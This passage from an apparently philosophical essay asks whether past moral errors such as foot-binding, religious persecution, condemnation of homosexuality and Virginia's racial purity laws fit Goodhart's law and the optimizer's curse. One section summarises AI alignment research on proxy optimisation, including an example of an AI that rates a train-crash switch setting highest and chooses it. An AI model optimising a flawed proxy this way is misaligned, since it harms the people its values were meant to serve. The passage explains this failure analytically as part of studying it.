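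By the twentieth century the belief about marriage was mostly false, at least in the countryside. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown et al., 2012) studied 7,314 rural women. Ninety-nine per cent of the women interviewed had married, though only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. In most regions, though not in Sichuan, binding made no significant difference to a woman's chance of marrying into a wealthier household. These findings are compatible with Fan and Wu's, because binding may have helped some families marry a daughter to a scholar before China abolished the examinations in 1905, and the belief may have persisted afterwards.

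Some people objected at the time. A woman from Sichuan, whom Brown and colleagues call Ms. Xu, was six when her mother bound her feet, fearing that the girl would otherwise never "find a mother-in-law". Her father was furious that "they were crippling her" and beat her mother over it. Xu resisted until she was fifteen, when her mother gave up. By then, the family had arranged for her to marry a cousin.

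Foot binding ended quickly. In one district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919. *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that the share among adult women in Taiwan fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920.

Appiah credits national honour with ending foot-binding in China. After Japan defeated China in 1895, the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that the custom made the Chinese "objects of ridicule" and their children weak. Mackie, in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, argues that foot-binding was a convention that had become a condition of marriage, so a family that gave it up alone would have harmed its daughter's prospects. In his account, parents solved this problem by pledging together not to bind their daughters' feet.

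Other researchers think the economy mattered more. One woman told Bossen and Gates, for their book *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, that her mother bound her feet when she was seven, warned that nobody would want her otherwise, and then sat her down to spin thread. According to Jiao's review, the book argues that industrialisation, rather than fashion or campaigns, ended foot-binding in villages. Cheap factory thread made girls' spinning worthless, which removed a reason to keep them sitting still. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that girls who made goods for sale were more likely to have bound feet, and that having heard of a government ban made no difference. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) found that women in Taiwan unbound their feet where sugarcane farming created work for them.

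This evidence has gaps. Whether a girl knew of a ban doesn't reliably show whether her parents did. In *How moral progress happens*, rosehadshar (2022) also points out that girls with bound feet spun no more thread per day than other girls, which is odd if binding was meant to keep them working. After a week with the secondary literature, she tentatively concludes that the moral campaign ended foot-binding years or decades sooner in the cities, but probably did not change when it ended in the villages. That seems the most reasonable reading for now. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips add that rural women still believed bound feet brought better marriages even as the custom died out, so behaviour in the villages seems to have changed before moral judgement did.

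### Religious uniformity

In sixteenth-century Europe, most Catholic and Protestant rulers agreed that a kingdom should have one religion. They thought uniformity pleased God, kept subjects loyal and saved souls. Three centuries earlier, Thomas Aquinas had argued that if rulers may execute forgers, who only corrupt money, they may execute heretics, who corrupt the faith that gives life to the soul. This argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who thinks heresy leads other people to hell.

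Experience sometimes led people to support persecution. Augustine at first opposed using force against the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa. He changed his mind after whole towns, including his own, became Catholic out of fear of the emperor's laws and, as he saw it, came to believe sincerely.

John Locke attacked the policy in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). He argued that force can make people go to church but cannot make them believe, and that only sincere belief saves anyone. The clergyman Jonas Proast replied that penalties could make people consider arguments they had been ignoring, which is roughly what Augustine thought he had seen. Both men thought salvation mattered, and on this point they disagreed about whether force could help bring it about.

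Historians disagree about how much such arguments achieved. Perez Zagorin, in *How the Idea of Religious Toleration Came to the West* (2003), gives thinkers like Locke much of the credit. Benjamin Kaplan, in *Divided by Faith* (2007), emphasises the practical arrangements that let people live beside neighbours whose religion they thought false. Dutch Catholics, for example, worshipped in churches hidden behind ordinary house fronts, which the authorities knowingly ignored. Decades of war that neither side could win had also made coexistence more attractive. Practical need probably came first in many places, and the argument that toleration was right, not just convenient, helped it last.

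Much of the old ideal of religious unity survives, since many believers still hope that everyone will come to share their faith. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that nobody should be forced in matters of religion, but it also restated that Catholicism was the one true religion.

### Homosexuality and the opposite mistake

Communities can also be wrong about what is bad. For centuries Christian churches called sex between men a sin, and many countries made it a crime. Psychiatrists later called homosexuality an illness, and in 1952 the American Psychiatric Association's first manual of mental disorders classed it as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". Defenders of these judgements thought they were protecting families, public decency and health.

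Most of the medical evidence that homosexuality was an illness came from studies of patients and prisoners. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of thirty gay and thirty straight men who were not patients or prisoners. She gave them standard personality tests and asked experts to pick out the gay men from the results, and the experts did no better than chance. The American Psychiatric Association kept homosexuality as a diagnosis anyway. Gay activists began to disrupt its meetings in 1970, and in 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke to its members as a gay colleague, wearing a mask to protect his career.

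Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist on the committee handling the question, then proposed that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly caused distress or general impairment. Homosexuality did not meet that test, and in December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove it from the list. Opponents forced a referendum, in which 58% of the members who voted backed the trustees. A diagnosis for people distressed by their own orientation remained in some form until 1987.

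Ronald Bayer, in *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981), treats the decision as largely a response to political pressure. The pressure was real, but Hooker's results were already sixteen years old, and protest seems to have made psychiatrists face evidence they could have considered much earlier. The vote removed a factual claim that had made the condemnation look scientific, though it did not settle the moral question, since being ill is not morally wrong.

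Buchanan and Powell call this sort of change "proper de-moralization". People de-moralise an act when they stop treating it as immoral, and they do so properly when the act was never wrong. Lending money at interest is another common example. The word "proper" matters because a community may also stop condemning something that really is wrong.

In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer likewise lists "fewer bad norms" as a type of progress separate from wider moral concern. He suggests that people who try new ways of living together can show their neighbours that a norm which seemed natural and inevitable is unnecessary. Openly gay couples probably changed many minds in this way. Those who wanted to marry were also asking to join an institution their opponents valued, so much of what the old prohibition was meant to protect has survived the prohibition's end.

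### Revolution, reform or drift

The philosopher Robert Baker classifies moral changes as revolutions, reforms or drift in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019). John Danaher summarises these categories in *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020). A revolution is an intentional change to a moral paradigm, which seems to mean a very general belief about what is right or good. A reform is an intentional change to particular rules but not to the paradigm. Drift is a change that nobody intended.

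Baker illustrates reform and drift with attitudes to children born outside marriage. In what he calls a reform, British campaigners won legal protection for these children by presenting them as innocent, without challenging the ideal of female chastity. The United States had no such campaign, but contraception, divorce and changing attitudes to sex gradually made the stigma pointless, which Baker calls drift.

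Baker counts the acceptance of homosexuality as a revolution because activists set out to replace the idea of deviance with one of personal freedom. British abolition also fits this category. Calhoun's defence of slavery arguably does too, since he deliberately tried to recast an admitted evil as a good. Baker can count it because he does not require a revolution to be an improvement. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues report in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* that he also treats Nazi medical ethics as a revolution.

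Duelling and foot-binding are harder to classify. Klenk and colleagues note that Appiah does not present the end of either practice as something anyone planned, which suggests drift. But Kang campaigned against foot-binding by appealing to strong children and national pride, which his opponents already valued. Foot-binding seems to have ended through reform in the cities and drift in the villages. Duelling ended mostly through drift, and the ideal of honour survived in a changed form. Religious toleration began largely through drift, while the later belief that everyone has a right to religious freedom was closer to a revolution.

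Danaher doubts that the categories are sharp, because Baker never says exactly what a paradigm is. Many gay activists argued that they were born that way. This argument accepts the old assumption that what is natural is all right, so it looks more like reform than revolution. Danaher also objects that "drift" suggests chance, although some unplanned changes are adaptations to new conditions. The end of village foot-binding is a good example if cheap factory thread caused it.

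The distinction still matters to the argument from past error. People could have found the mistake behind a reform using values they already held, so a revolution is better evidence that a community's values may keep its members from seeing an error. However, few of these cases are entirely revolutions.

Argument alone didn't bring about any of these changes either. The philosophers whom Klenk and colleagues survey disagree about whether honour, determined dissidents or material conditions matter most, but agree that rational argument alone never brings about a moral revolution. The objections to duelling and foot-binding were centuries old before most people acted on them. Critics had already seen the mistake, but they lacked an audience with a reason to listen.

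### Which goods did people misidentify?

Foot-binding is the best candidate for a misidentified good in the strict sense. Poets and ballad singers praised the tiny foot itself, and some admirers would presumably have found it beautiful even if it hadn't helped women marry. They were wrong to value that beauty above a child's ability to walk, but if beauty is a matter of taste, they were not mistaken in finding bound feet beautiful.

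Most of the other practices were bad means to real goods. Calhoun wanted social peace, Wellington wanted respect, and persecutors wanted to save souls. Someone who valued racial purity for its own sake is a clearer example of a mistaken good than any of these.

However, the surviving arguments may make the past look more reasonable than it was. Calhoun was speaking to a Senate full of northerners, so he had to appeal to things they valued too. A planter who simply thought it splendid to be a master would have had little reason to say so there.

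| Case | Real good at stake | False facts | Narrow concern | Bad ranking | Misidentified good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Social peace, care in old age | Yes | Yes, chiefly | Yes | Only if mastery was an end in itself |
| Duelling | Respect | Few | No | Yes, chiefly | Partly, if fighting itself seemed noble |
| Foot-binding | Beauty, a good marriage | Yes | Partly | Yes | Probably, for those who prized the tiny foot itself |
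| Religious uniformity | Salvation, social peace | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Only if conformity was an end in itself |
| Condemning homosexuality | Family, health | Yes | Yes | Partly | No: a harmless thing taken for a wrong |

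## Does Goodhart's law describe what went wrong?

Duellists wanted respect and persecutors wanted to save souls, so both pursued something that stood in for a good that people still value. Goodhart's law might explain why the results were so bad. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Optimising here means choosing or acting to get more of the proxy. The law describes a case only if there was a goal behind the proxy, the proxy tracked that goal at first, and the link broke because people pursued the proxy.

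### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples come mostly from statistics and public policy, but all four mechanisms have moral counterparts.

In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Suppose a parish wants to honour its most generous member and chooses by reputation. The winner is probably generous, but probably also had gifts that happened to get noticed, and so is likely to be less generous than people think. Nobody can avoid this effect while the proxy is imperfect.

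Extremal failure happens when people push the proxy into a range where it no longer correlates with the goal. In ordinary life, loyal people tend to be good friends, but someone whose loyalty has no limits will help a friend cover up a murder. The failure may occur because the rule people learned from ordinary cases was only roughly right, or because the world works differently at the extreme. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

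In causal failure, someone produces the proxy directly, without producing the thing it used to indicate. Children who feel sorry usually apologise, so an apology is a sign of remorse. A parent who forces a child to apologise may get the words without the remorse. Locke's objection to religious persecution has the same structure, since he argued that force can make people attend church without making them believe. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this failure can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly, because that person's own action changes it.

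Adversarial failure involves other people with goals of their own. If a town gives its best offices to the pious, ambitious people will start praying in public. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and ended up with more cobras because people bred them for the money.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to counting regressional failure as a form of Goodhart's law, because it doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and any definition that includes it is very broad. Every fallible judgement contains some error, so if regressional failure counts, saying that Goodhart's law applies to moral judgement means little more than that moral judgements are fallible. The claim would be informative if it meant that one of the other three mechanisms was at work.

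### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Regressional failure is still worth working through, because it can look like a reason to distrust one's best judgement, and usually it isn't one.

Suppose a community is choosing among 100 ways of life. Each has a true value, and the community's judgement of that value equals the true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

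The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so judged values have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best-judged way of life scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. True value and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of any score. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.8, half of what the community expected.

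The community should still choose the way of life with the highest score. One picked at random has an average true value of 0, and any option with a lower score has a lower expected value. Even with perfect judgement, the community would get only about 2.5. Searching more widely also helps, because the winner among 10,000 options would score about 5.4 and have a true value of about 2.7. The gap between score and true value would grow, but the community would still be better off. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, draws the same conclusion about charities. Some other charity may well be better than the one that looks best, but nobody knows which, so the one that looks best is still the best bet.

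Lewis also warns against assuming that such results come from pursuing one quality at the expense of others. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. This could happen even if they hadn't neglected the rest of their game to practise serving, because many more players have serves that are merely very fast, and a few of those players will be exceptional at everything else. Likewise, if a community's most admired ideal turns out not to be the best one, that alone doesn't show that anyone took it too far.

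Decision theorists call the gap between expected and actual value the optimizer's curse. The name seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The blogger lukeprog quotes a textbook example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, in which every option is really worth 0 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate then seems to be worth about 0.85 when there are three options, and about 2 when there are thirty.

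The advice changes when people judge some options much less accurately than others. A commenter on lukeprog's post imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their estimates are very rough and range from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 looks best only because its estimate has the largest error.

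Smith and Winkler propose moving every estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moving the least reliable estimates furthest. In the model above, this means dividing each judged value by one plus the variance of its error. An ideal judged at 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, then has an expected true value of 1.6. An ideal judged at 3, with an error standard deviation of 2, has an expected true value of only 0.6.

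Some moral judgements are probably much more error-prone than others. Most people know something about hunger, but nobody in 1924 could have known much about what an unmixed race would be worth to later generations. An ideal credited with enormous value on little evidence therefore deserves a bigger discount than a modest one that people have tested in daily life. It's hard to say how much bigger, because a community can check its moral judgements mostly against other moral judgements, whereas a business can compare its past forecasts with its profits.

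### When further pursuit is useless or harmful

In the calculation, selecting harder always did some good. That depended on normally distributed errors, which are hardly ever huge. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study other kinds of error. They also assume that the measure equals the goal plus an error, and they keep only the options that score above a threshold, which they then raise.

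The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. Height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

When the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is also normally distributed, it keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

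Suppose instead that the goal has a ceiling and the errors have a somewhat heavier, exponential tail. As the threshold rises, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further pursuit is useless. If the errors follow a power law, whose tail is heavier still, the goal improves, then falls sharply, eventually to where it would have been with no selection. This is the strong form, in which further pursuit does harm. The goal can add only so much to a score, so an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. Poor options are as likely as good ones to have such errors, so the score no longer helps to tell them apart.

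This can happen even with a very good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few people would claim that their moral judgements are that accurate.

Heavy tails can also make a measure more reliable at high scores. If true values have a heavier tail than errors, an enormous score most likely reflects an enormous good. The early abolitionists made an extreme judgement about slavery, and they were right. Whether to distrust extreme moral claims therefore depends on whether great goods or great errors are more common, and nobody has a good way of measuring that.

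In the cases so far, the worst outcome is losing everything that selection had gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which the goal gets worse without limit, by letting the largest errors occur among the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi found another in which pursuing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. The moral equivalent would be a community that overrates practices most when they are worst. This can happen when a practice silences its victims, because the community then doesn't hear from the people who could correct its judgement.

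Pursuing something can also change the people who judge it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. They scored it with a measure of user satisfaction that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure achieved less than 2% of what the best version achieved on the goal. They don't treat this simple example as compelling evidence about real systems, and it is even weaker evidence about morality. But communities raise their children to admire what they already pursue, so widespread approval of a goal may partly result from pursuing it.

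### Familiar cases and extreme ones

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, applies these ideas to morality, starting with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when researchers ask about positive emotions. Children learn the word "happy" from easy examples of happy or unhappy people, such as a millionaire with a loving family or a prisoner in chronic pain, and both survey questions would classify these people the same way. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts and not notice until someone asks them whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

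Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Under every moral system, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because a system seems plausible only if it matches the accepted answers in familiar cases. At the extremes, the systems lead to very different conclusions. Utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible, might imply that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might imply that we should sing songs of praise for ever. He compares the systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map.

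Alexander notes that moral views diverge more severely than correlated traits usually do. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a utilitarian's ideal universe might be an abomination to a religious believer. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this divergence is closer to extremal failure than to regressional failure.

He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think ethics is about our own conception of morality. Anyone who believes in moral facts can "just do the thing that's actually ethical". But if the familiar cases fit several moral systems equally well, someone who believes in moral facts has a problem too, because they can't tell from those cases which system is right at the extremes. Whether there are any true values for a proxy to miss is a separate question.

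The historical cases raise a bigger difficulty for Alexander, because he treats familiar cases as the part of morality that people get right. Marriage between neighbours was familiar in Virginia, and slavery was familiar wherever people practised it. Slaveholders could agree that stealing from the poor was wrong while taking all of a poor person's labour. A theory about extremes doesn't explain why people made these mistakes about everyday life.

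Alexander's argument may apply better to the future. One of his readers comments that technology keeps turning extreme cases into real choices, where the old moral rules give less guidance.

### When is an imperfect proxy disastrous?

Alexander's extreme worlds come from pursuing one good and ignoring the rest. Neth examines proxies that leave out goods in this way, using a model that the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several good features, and resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The proxy omits at least one feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, someone could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes, and raise the proxy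 further.

In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty. Given his limit on resources, the best possible world has about 3.3 units of each, or 6.6 in total. A society that pursues only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a large loss if it started with 3 units of each (6 in total), but a slight gain if it started with 2 units of each (4 in total).

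So maximising an incomplete proxy need not make things worse. Neth argues that it eventually will if the present world contains some of a neglected good and any world with the minimum of that good would be worse than the present one. These conditions seem to hold for many goods. A city that pursued wealth until it had no friendship left would probably be worse than most cities today. But the result doesn't show how soon the harm would begin.

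A proxy may also be what Neth calls locally valid, meaning that pursuing it improves things for a while. People can use such a proxy fairly safely if they stop when things start to get worse, but Neth concedes that the change is often hard to notice. It would be even harder to notice for a community that had mistaken the proxy for the good itself, since the community would see every increase in the proxy as an improvement.

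*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) found that including every good in the proxy doesn't remove the danger. The paper examines a fear in AI safety that human value is fragile, so that a powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of it would bring about a terrible world. In the paper's model, researchers check that an AI's values, which are the proxy, are close to human ones and then let the AI optimise the world without limit. A proxy is catastrophic if this drives human value to its lowest possible level.

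In one example from Cross and colleagues, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings between them. The AI and the humans agree exactly on the value of three settings. The fourth makes two trains crash, but the AI rates it highest and so chooses it. Cross and colleagues also proved that in worlds that vary continuously, catastrophic proxies exist however strict the check is, as long as it allows any error. A proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still go wrong in a tiny region around the worst outcome.

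They then considered proxies that include every good but weigh them wrongly. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely. Such an AI will always take a chance to increase one good without reducing the others. The danger therefore depends on how bad the worst option is among those where no good can be increased without reducing another. If that option is decent, the proxy is tolerable. Duellists made this sort of mistake when they ranked reputation above life, and their worst option included a death.

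These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned with human values. Human communities also never optimise without limit, because their members get tired, disagree with one another and run out of money. Even Virginia's legislators gave up compulsory racial registration partly because of the expense.

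### Was racial purity ever a proxy?

Defenders of racial purity said it served other goals, mostly healthy children and social peace. It is much less clear that purity ever tracked either of them. The claims about health were false from the start. Same-race couples in Virginia probably did live more peacefully than mixed couples, but only because the law and the neighbours punished mixed couples.

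Perhaps the connection was older, and marrying within a small group may once have helped its members keep their land and language and trust one another. This is speculation, and it would justify a preference for marrying people one knows, not a wish to protect a "white race" made up of millions of strangers.

The history also doesn't fit Goodhart's law. If purity had been a useful proxy that people pushed too far, a mild version should have done some good before the strict version did harm. There is no sign that Virginia's looser definitions of "white" before 1924 benefited anyone, except by giving white people advantages over others. The harm grew as officials pursued purity harder, but pursuing it had not done good earlier. Most likely, purity was worthless from the start and people mistook it for a good, rather than taking a useful proxy too far.

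Goodhart's law could still describe the case if the real proxy was the community's approval, not purity. Most things that communities approve of, such as feeding children and keeping promises, are good. Purity would then be like the box marked 60, an option with a high score and a large error. This reading is coherent, but it turns the case into regressional failure, and so comes close to saying only that people approved of something bad. It also treats the error as random, whereas White Virginians overrated an ideal that kept them dominant, and a bias like that would distort many of their judgements in the same direction.

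The law is more useful for explaining how purity won support in the 1920s. People trusted doctors and scientists about health, often with good reason. Campaigners who already wanted racial separation could gain some of that trust by presenting separation as a finding about heredity. This is adversarial failure, because scientific language had been a fairly good sign of truth until people with another goal learned to use it. Lombardo's view that eugenics served as a facade fits this explanation, although Plecker, at least, seems to have believed what he wrote.

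### Honour and the other cases

Honour fits Goodhart's law better. People need to know whose word they can trust and who will stand by them in danger. A man who takes a risk to defend his word gives some evidence that he means it, so readiness to answer insults was plausibly correlated with honesty and courage at first, though it is hard to say how closely.

The connection between reputation and honesty weakened once men pursued the reputation for its own sake. When gentlemen judged one another by their willingness to fight, a liar could keep his honour by fighting, while an honest man who refused could lose his. This is causal failure, because fighting a duel earned a man the reputation without making him honest. A quarrelsome man could also provoke insults so he could answer them, which is adversarial failure.

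Later events support this reading. People who gave up duelling still wanted to know whom they could trust, and their idea of honour moved towards integrity, which is a better guide. Americans who gave up the ideal of racial purity did not need a better substitute, because that ideal had only ever provided status.

Foot-binding partly fits Goodhart's law. A matchmaker may once have learned something about a girl's diligence from her small feet, but by the twentieth century binding made little difference to whom most rural women married. Foot size therefore looks like a proxy that stopped working, though binding had caused girls pain long before then. Compulsory worship also fits, as a causal failure, if Locke was right that force cannot produce belief.

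Slavery fits Goodhart's law badly, because planters already enslaved people for other reasons when Calhoun called slavery a good. The main error was to discount the interests of enslaved people, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of proxies. The condemnation of homosexuality doesn't fit either, because condemning it had never protected anyone's health.

### What the law adds

Goodhart's law predicts that moral mistakes do most harm where people pursue a supposed good hardest. If we knew only that people make moral mistakes, we wouldn't know where to look for them.

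Part of this prediction is trivial, because pursuing a worthless thing harder also does more harm. The suffering in Virginia grew with Plecker's efforts even though purity had probably never tracked any good. A link between zeal and harm is therefore weak evidence for Goodhart's law. An ideal that did good in moderation and then harm in excess would be better evidence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also suggests that the harm should fall on the goods the ideal leaves out. A community could test one of its ideals by looking at what people give up for it without counting it as a loss.

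Goodhart's law gives no reason to think that any particular present value is a proxy. Someone has to show that separately, by identifying a goal behind the value and providing evidence that the two have diverged.

It also misses many of the worst wrongs, which people committed with little zeal. Planters were hardly pursuing an ideal before Calhoun's generation began to praise slavery. They did enormous harm by carrying on as usual and giving little thought to the people they enslaved. Anyone who looked for moral error only in the causes people pursued most fervently would have overlooked slavery for centuries.

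## How can we call the old judgements mistakes if our own may be mistaken?

Calling racial purity a mistake is a present-day moral judgement, which is a problem for anyone who uses the case to show that present moral judgement is untrustworthy.

1. The evidence is that people in the past judged wrongly, for example about racial purity.
2. We know they judged wrongly only because we now judge that racial purity is worthless.
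3. If present moral judgements are untrustworthy, so is that one.
4. Without it, history shows only that people changed their minds.

Anyone who accepts the sceptical conclusion therefore seems to lose the reason for accepting it.

But this doesn't restore confidence in present judgement. A man who remembers dozens of occasions when his memory was wrong should be wary of it whether or not those recollections are accurate. If they are, his memory often fails, and if they aren't, it is failing now.

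Moral history allows a similar argument. Virginia's lawmakers judged in 1924 that racial purity was a great good, and nearly everyone now judges that it is worthless. If these judgements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a confident community can be badly wrong about what is good. We can conclude this without deciding which community was wrong. This version of the argument relies very little on present judgement, but it proves less, because it can't show how many past societies were wrong.

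### Keeping the firmest judgements

We can doubt some of our moral judgements without doubting all of them. Someone can be sure that slavery was wrong and unsure about prisons or inheritance. *Michael Huemer's Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, a set of notes on the philosopher's book, reports his view that universal scepticism refutes itself, because if it were true nobody could be justified in asserting it. More limited doubts need not have this problem.

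G. E. Moore defended common sense in a similar way. When he was more certain of an ordinary belief than of a sceptic's premises, he kept the belief and rejected a premise. McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* examines what this kind of argument implies for ethics. It begins with Moore's question of how "on earth" anyone is to decide which of two things it is rational to be most certain of.

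Agreement may be a guide to which moral judgements to keep. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), notes that many philosophers start from the wrongness of slavery because hardly anyone now disputes it. On this approach, wide agreement is good evidence that a judgement is justified, just as agreement among several colleagues is good evidence of when a meeting starts, though in both cases other evidence can outweigh it. However, nearly all Americans disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958, so a firm and popular judgement can still be wrong. Keeping the firmest judgements is reasonable, but people need a further reason to think these are the right ones to keep.

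### Borrowing the opponent's premises

A sceptic can argue from what other people believe, without relying on any moral judgement of their own. This is a reductio, an argument that assumes a claim to show that it leads to trouble. Someone who trusts present moral judgement believes that earlier communities went badly wrong, for example about racial purity. Unless that person has an independent reason to think people today are different, they should trust present judgement less.

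According to the notes on his book, Huemer thinks a universal sceptic cannot use even a reductio. A sceptic who doubts only morality is better off, because they can still rely on logic and historical facts.

But a reductio shows only that some beliefs conflict, not which one to give up. Most people would probably keep their trust in present judgement and deny that they resemble their ancestors. They can do this without contradiction, just as an astronomer can trust modern astronomy while thinking that most earlier astronomers were wrong. But they then need to explain why their ancestors went wrong and they did not.

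### Failing by the standards of the time

Some past judgements failed by standards that their own holders accepted. Virginians who opposed intermarriage because they believed it produced sickly children cared about children's health, but they were wrong about the facts. We can call their judgement a mistake without relying on modern moral judgements.

The APA post applies this test to the claim that homosexuality is wrong because it is unnatural. The factual part, that homosexuality is unnatural, is false on any ordinary meaning of "natural", because many other animals show homosexual behaviour. The moral part, that whatever is unnatural is wrong, implies that anaesthesia at the dentist's is also wrong, which hardly anyone would accept.

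The dentist example is an appeal to treat like cases alike. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) describes such consistency reasoning as an important cause of moral change. In one of its examples, a dog owner condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. When a friend asks what the difference is, the owner must find one or change their mind about one of the two practices. The owner will probably change their mind about the meat, but could instead stop condemning dog fighting. Similarly, Virginia banned only interracial marriages that involved a white person, and it could have removed that inconsistency by banning the others too.

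Judge Holt, who wanted to preserve the white race whatever the basis for that wish, is a harder case. Someone can value racial purity for its own sake without getting any facts wrong or being inconsistent. Looking for factual errors and inconsistency can therefore establish many past mistakes without relying on present values, but not the mistakes about what is good that matter most to the argument. For those, people have to rely on present judgement or on the mere fact that past and present judgements contradict each other.

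### Was purity good for them?

Relativists deny that there is a contradiction. They think moral judgements are true or false only relative to a society, so white Virginians were right by their society's standards and we are right by ours. If nobody was wrong, history gives us no reason to expect that we are wrong.

This makes it hard to criticise any majority. The APA post cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 94% of Swedes but 7% of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality. A relativist could say that growing acceptance is progress in Sweden but not in Nigeria. The majority's opinion would then count as the moral truth against gay Nigerians, who face long prison sentences, mob violence and, in some areas, death by stoning. The post adds that cultures blend into one another, so it is unclear where one standard stops and the next begins.

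The same difficulty arises within a single state, Virginia. Under simple relativism, George Nelson of the Rappahannock was mistaken when he protested if the legislature spoke for the society. If Nelson's people had their own standard, he and Plecker were both right, even though Plecker refused to count Nelson's relatives as Indians. Simple relativism also protects present values too well, because it implies that a society can never be wrong about its own basic commitments and that anyone trying to reform them is wrong until the society accepts the change.

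Some relativists leave more room for criticism. Sodoma's *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life* discusses philosophers who think people created morality to do a job. David Wong thinks the job is to help people cooperate and reconcile their own conflicting inclinations, while J. David Velleman thinks it is to make people intelligible to one another. On both views, a change counts as progress if it helps morality do its job better, and different societies can improve without arriving at the same values.

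A relativist of this kind can say that Virginia's morality was defective, but the verdict depends on which function they assign to morality. Philip Kitcher, who also takes a functional view, thinks morality exists to remedy failures of altruism, and Virginia's law plainly made those worse. A strict colour line, however, might have made people's behaviour quite easy to interpret. Sodoma acknowledges the worry that functional views could approve norms we consider immoral, and assumes that some version can avoid this. Checking that assumption seems to require relying on present moral judgement again.

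### Did they mean something different?

People in the past may instead have used different moral concepts, in which case we misunderstand them when we say they were wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery and brutality "thick" because they describe something and evaluate it at the same time. When an eighteenth-century family said that an unmarried daughter had lost her honour, they may have been right in their sense of the word. People today no longer use "honour" that way, so they don't say that she kept it either.

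"Racial purity" may be another such concept, since it both describes unmixed ancestry and praises it. But giving up the concept is already a criticism, because it implies that unmixed ancestry does not deserve the praise. Virginians also sometimes used concepts that we still use. Judge Bazile called the Lovings' marriage a serious crime. We still call some acts serious crimes, but he was wrong to say it of their marriage.

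People with different concepts can also disagree about what to do, such as whether a clerk should issue a marriage licence. Sodoma calls moral outlooks incompatible in this practical sense when they require conflicting actions. She also points out an odd consequence of Bernard Williams's view. He thought judgements using thick concepts were the best candidates for ethical knowledge, and that reflecting in more abstract terms, such as "right", could destroy that knowledge. If so, Virginians who began to ask whether purity was really good might have come to know less about ethics.

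### Do values merely drift?

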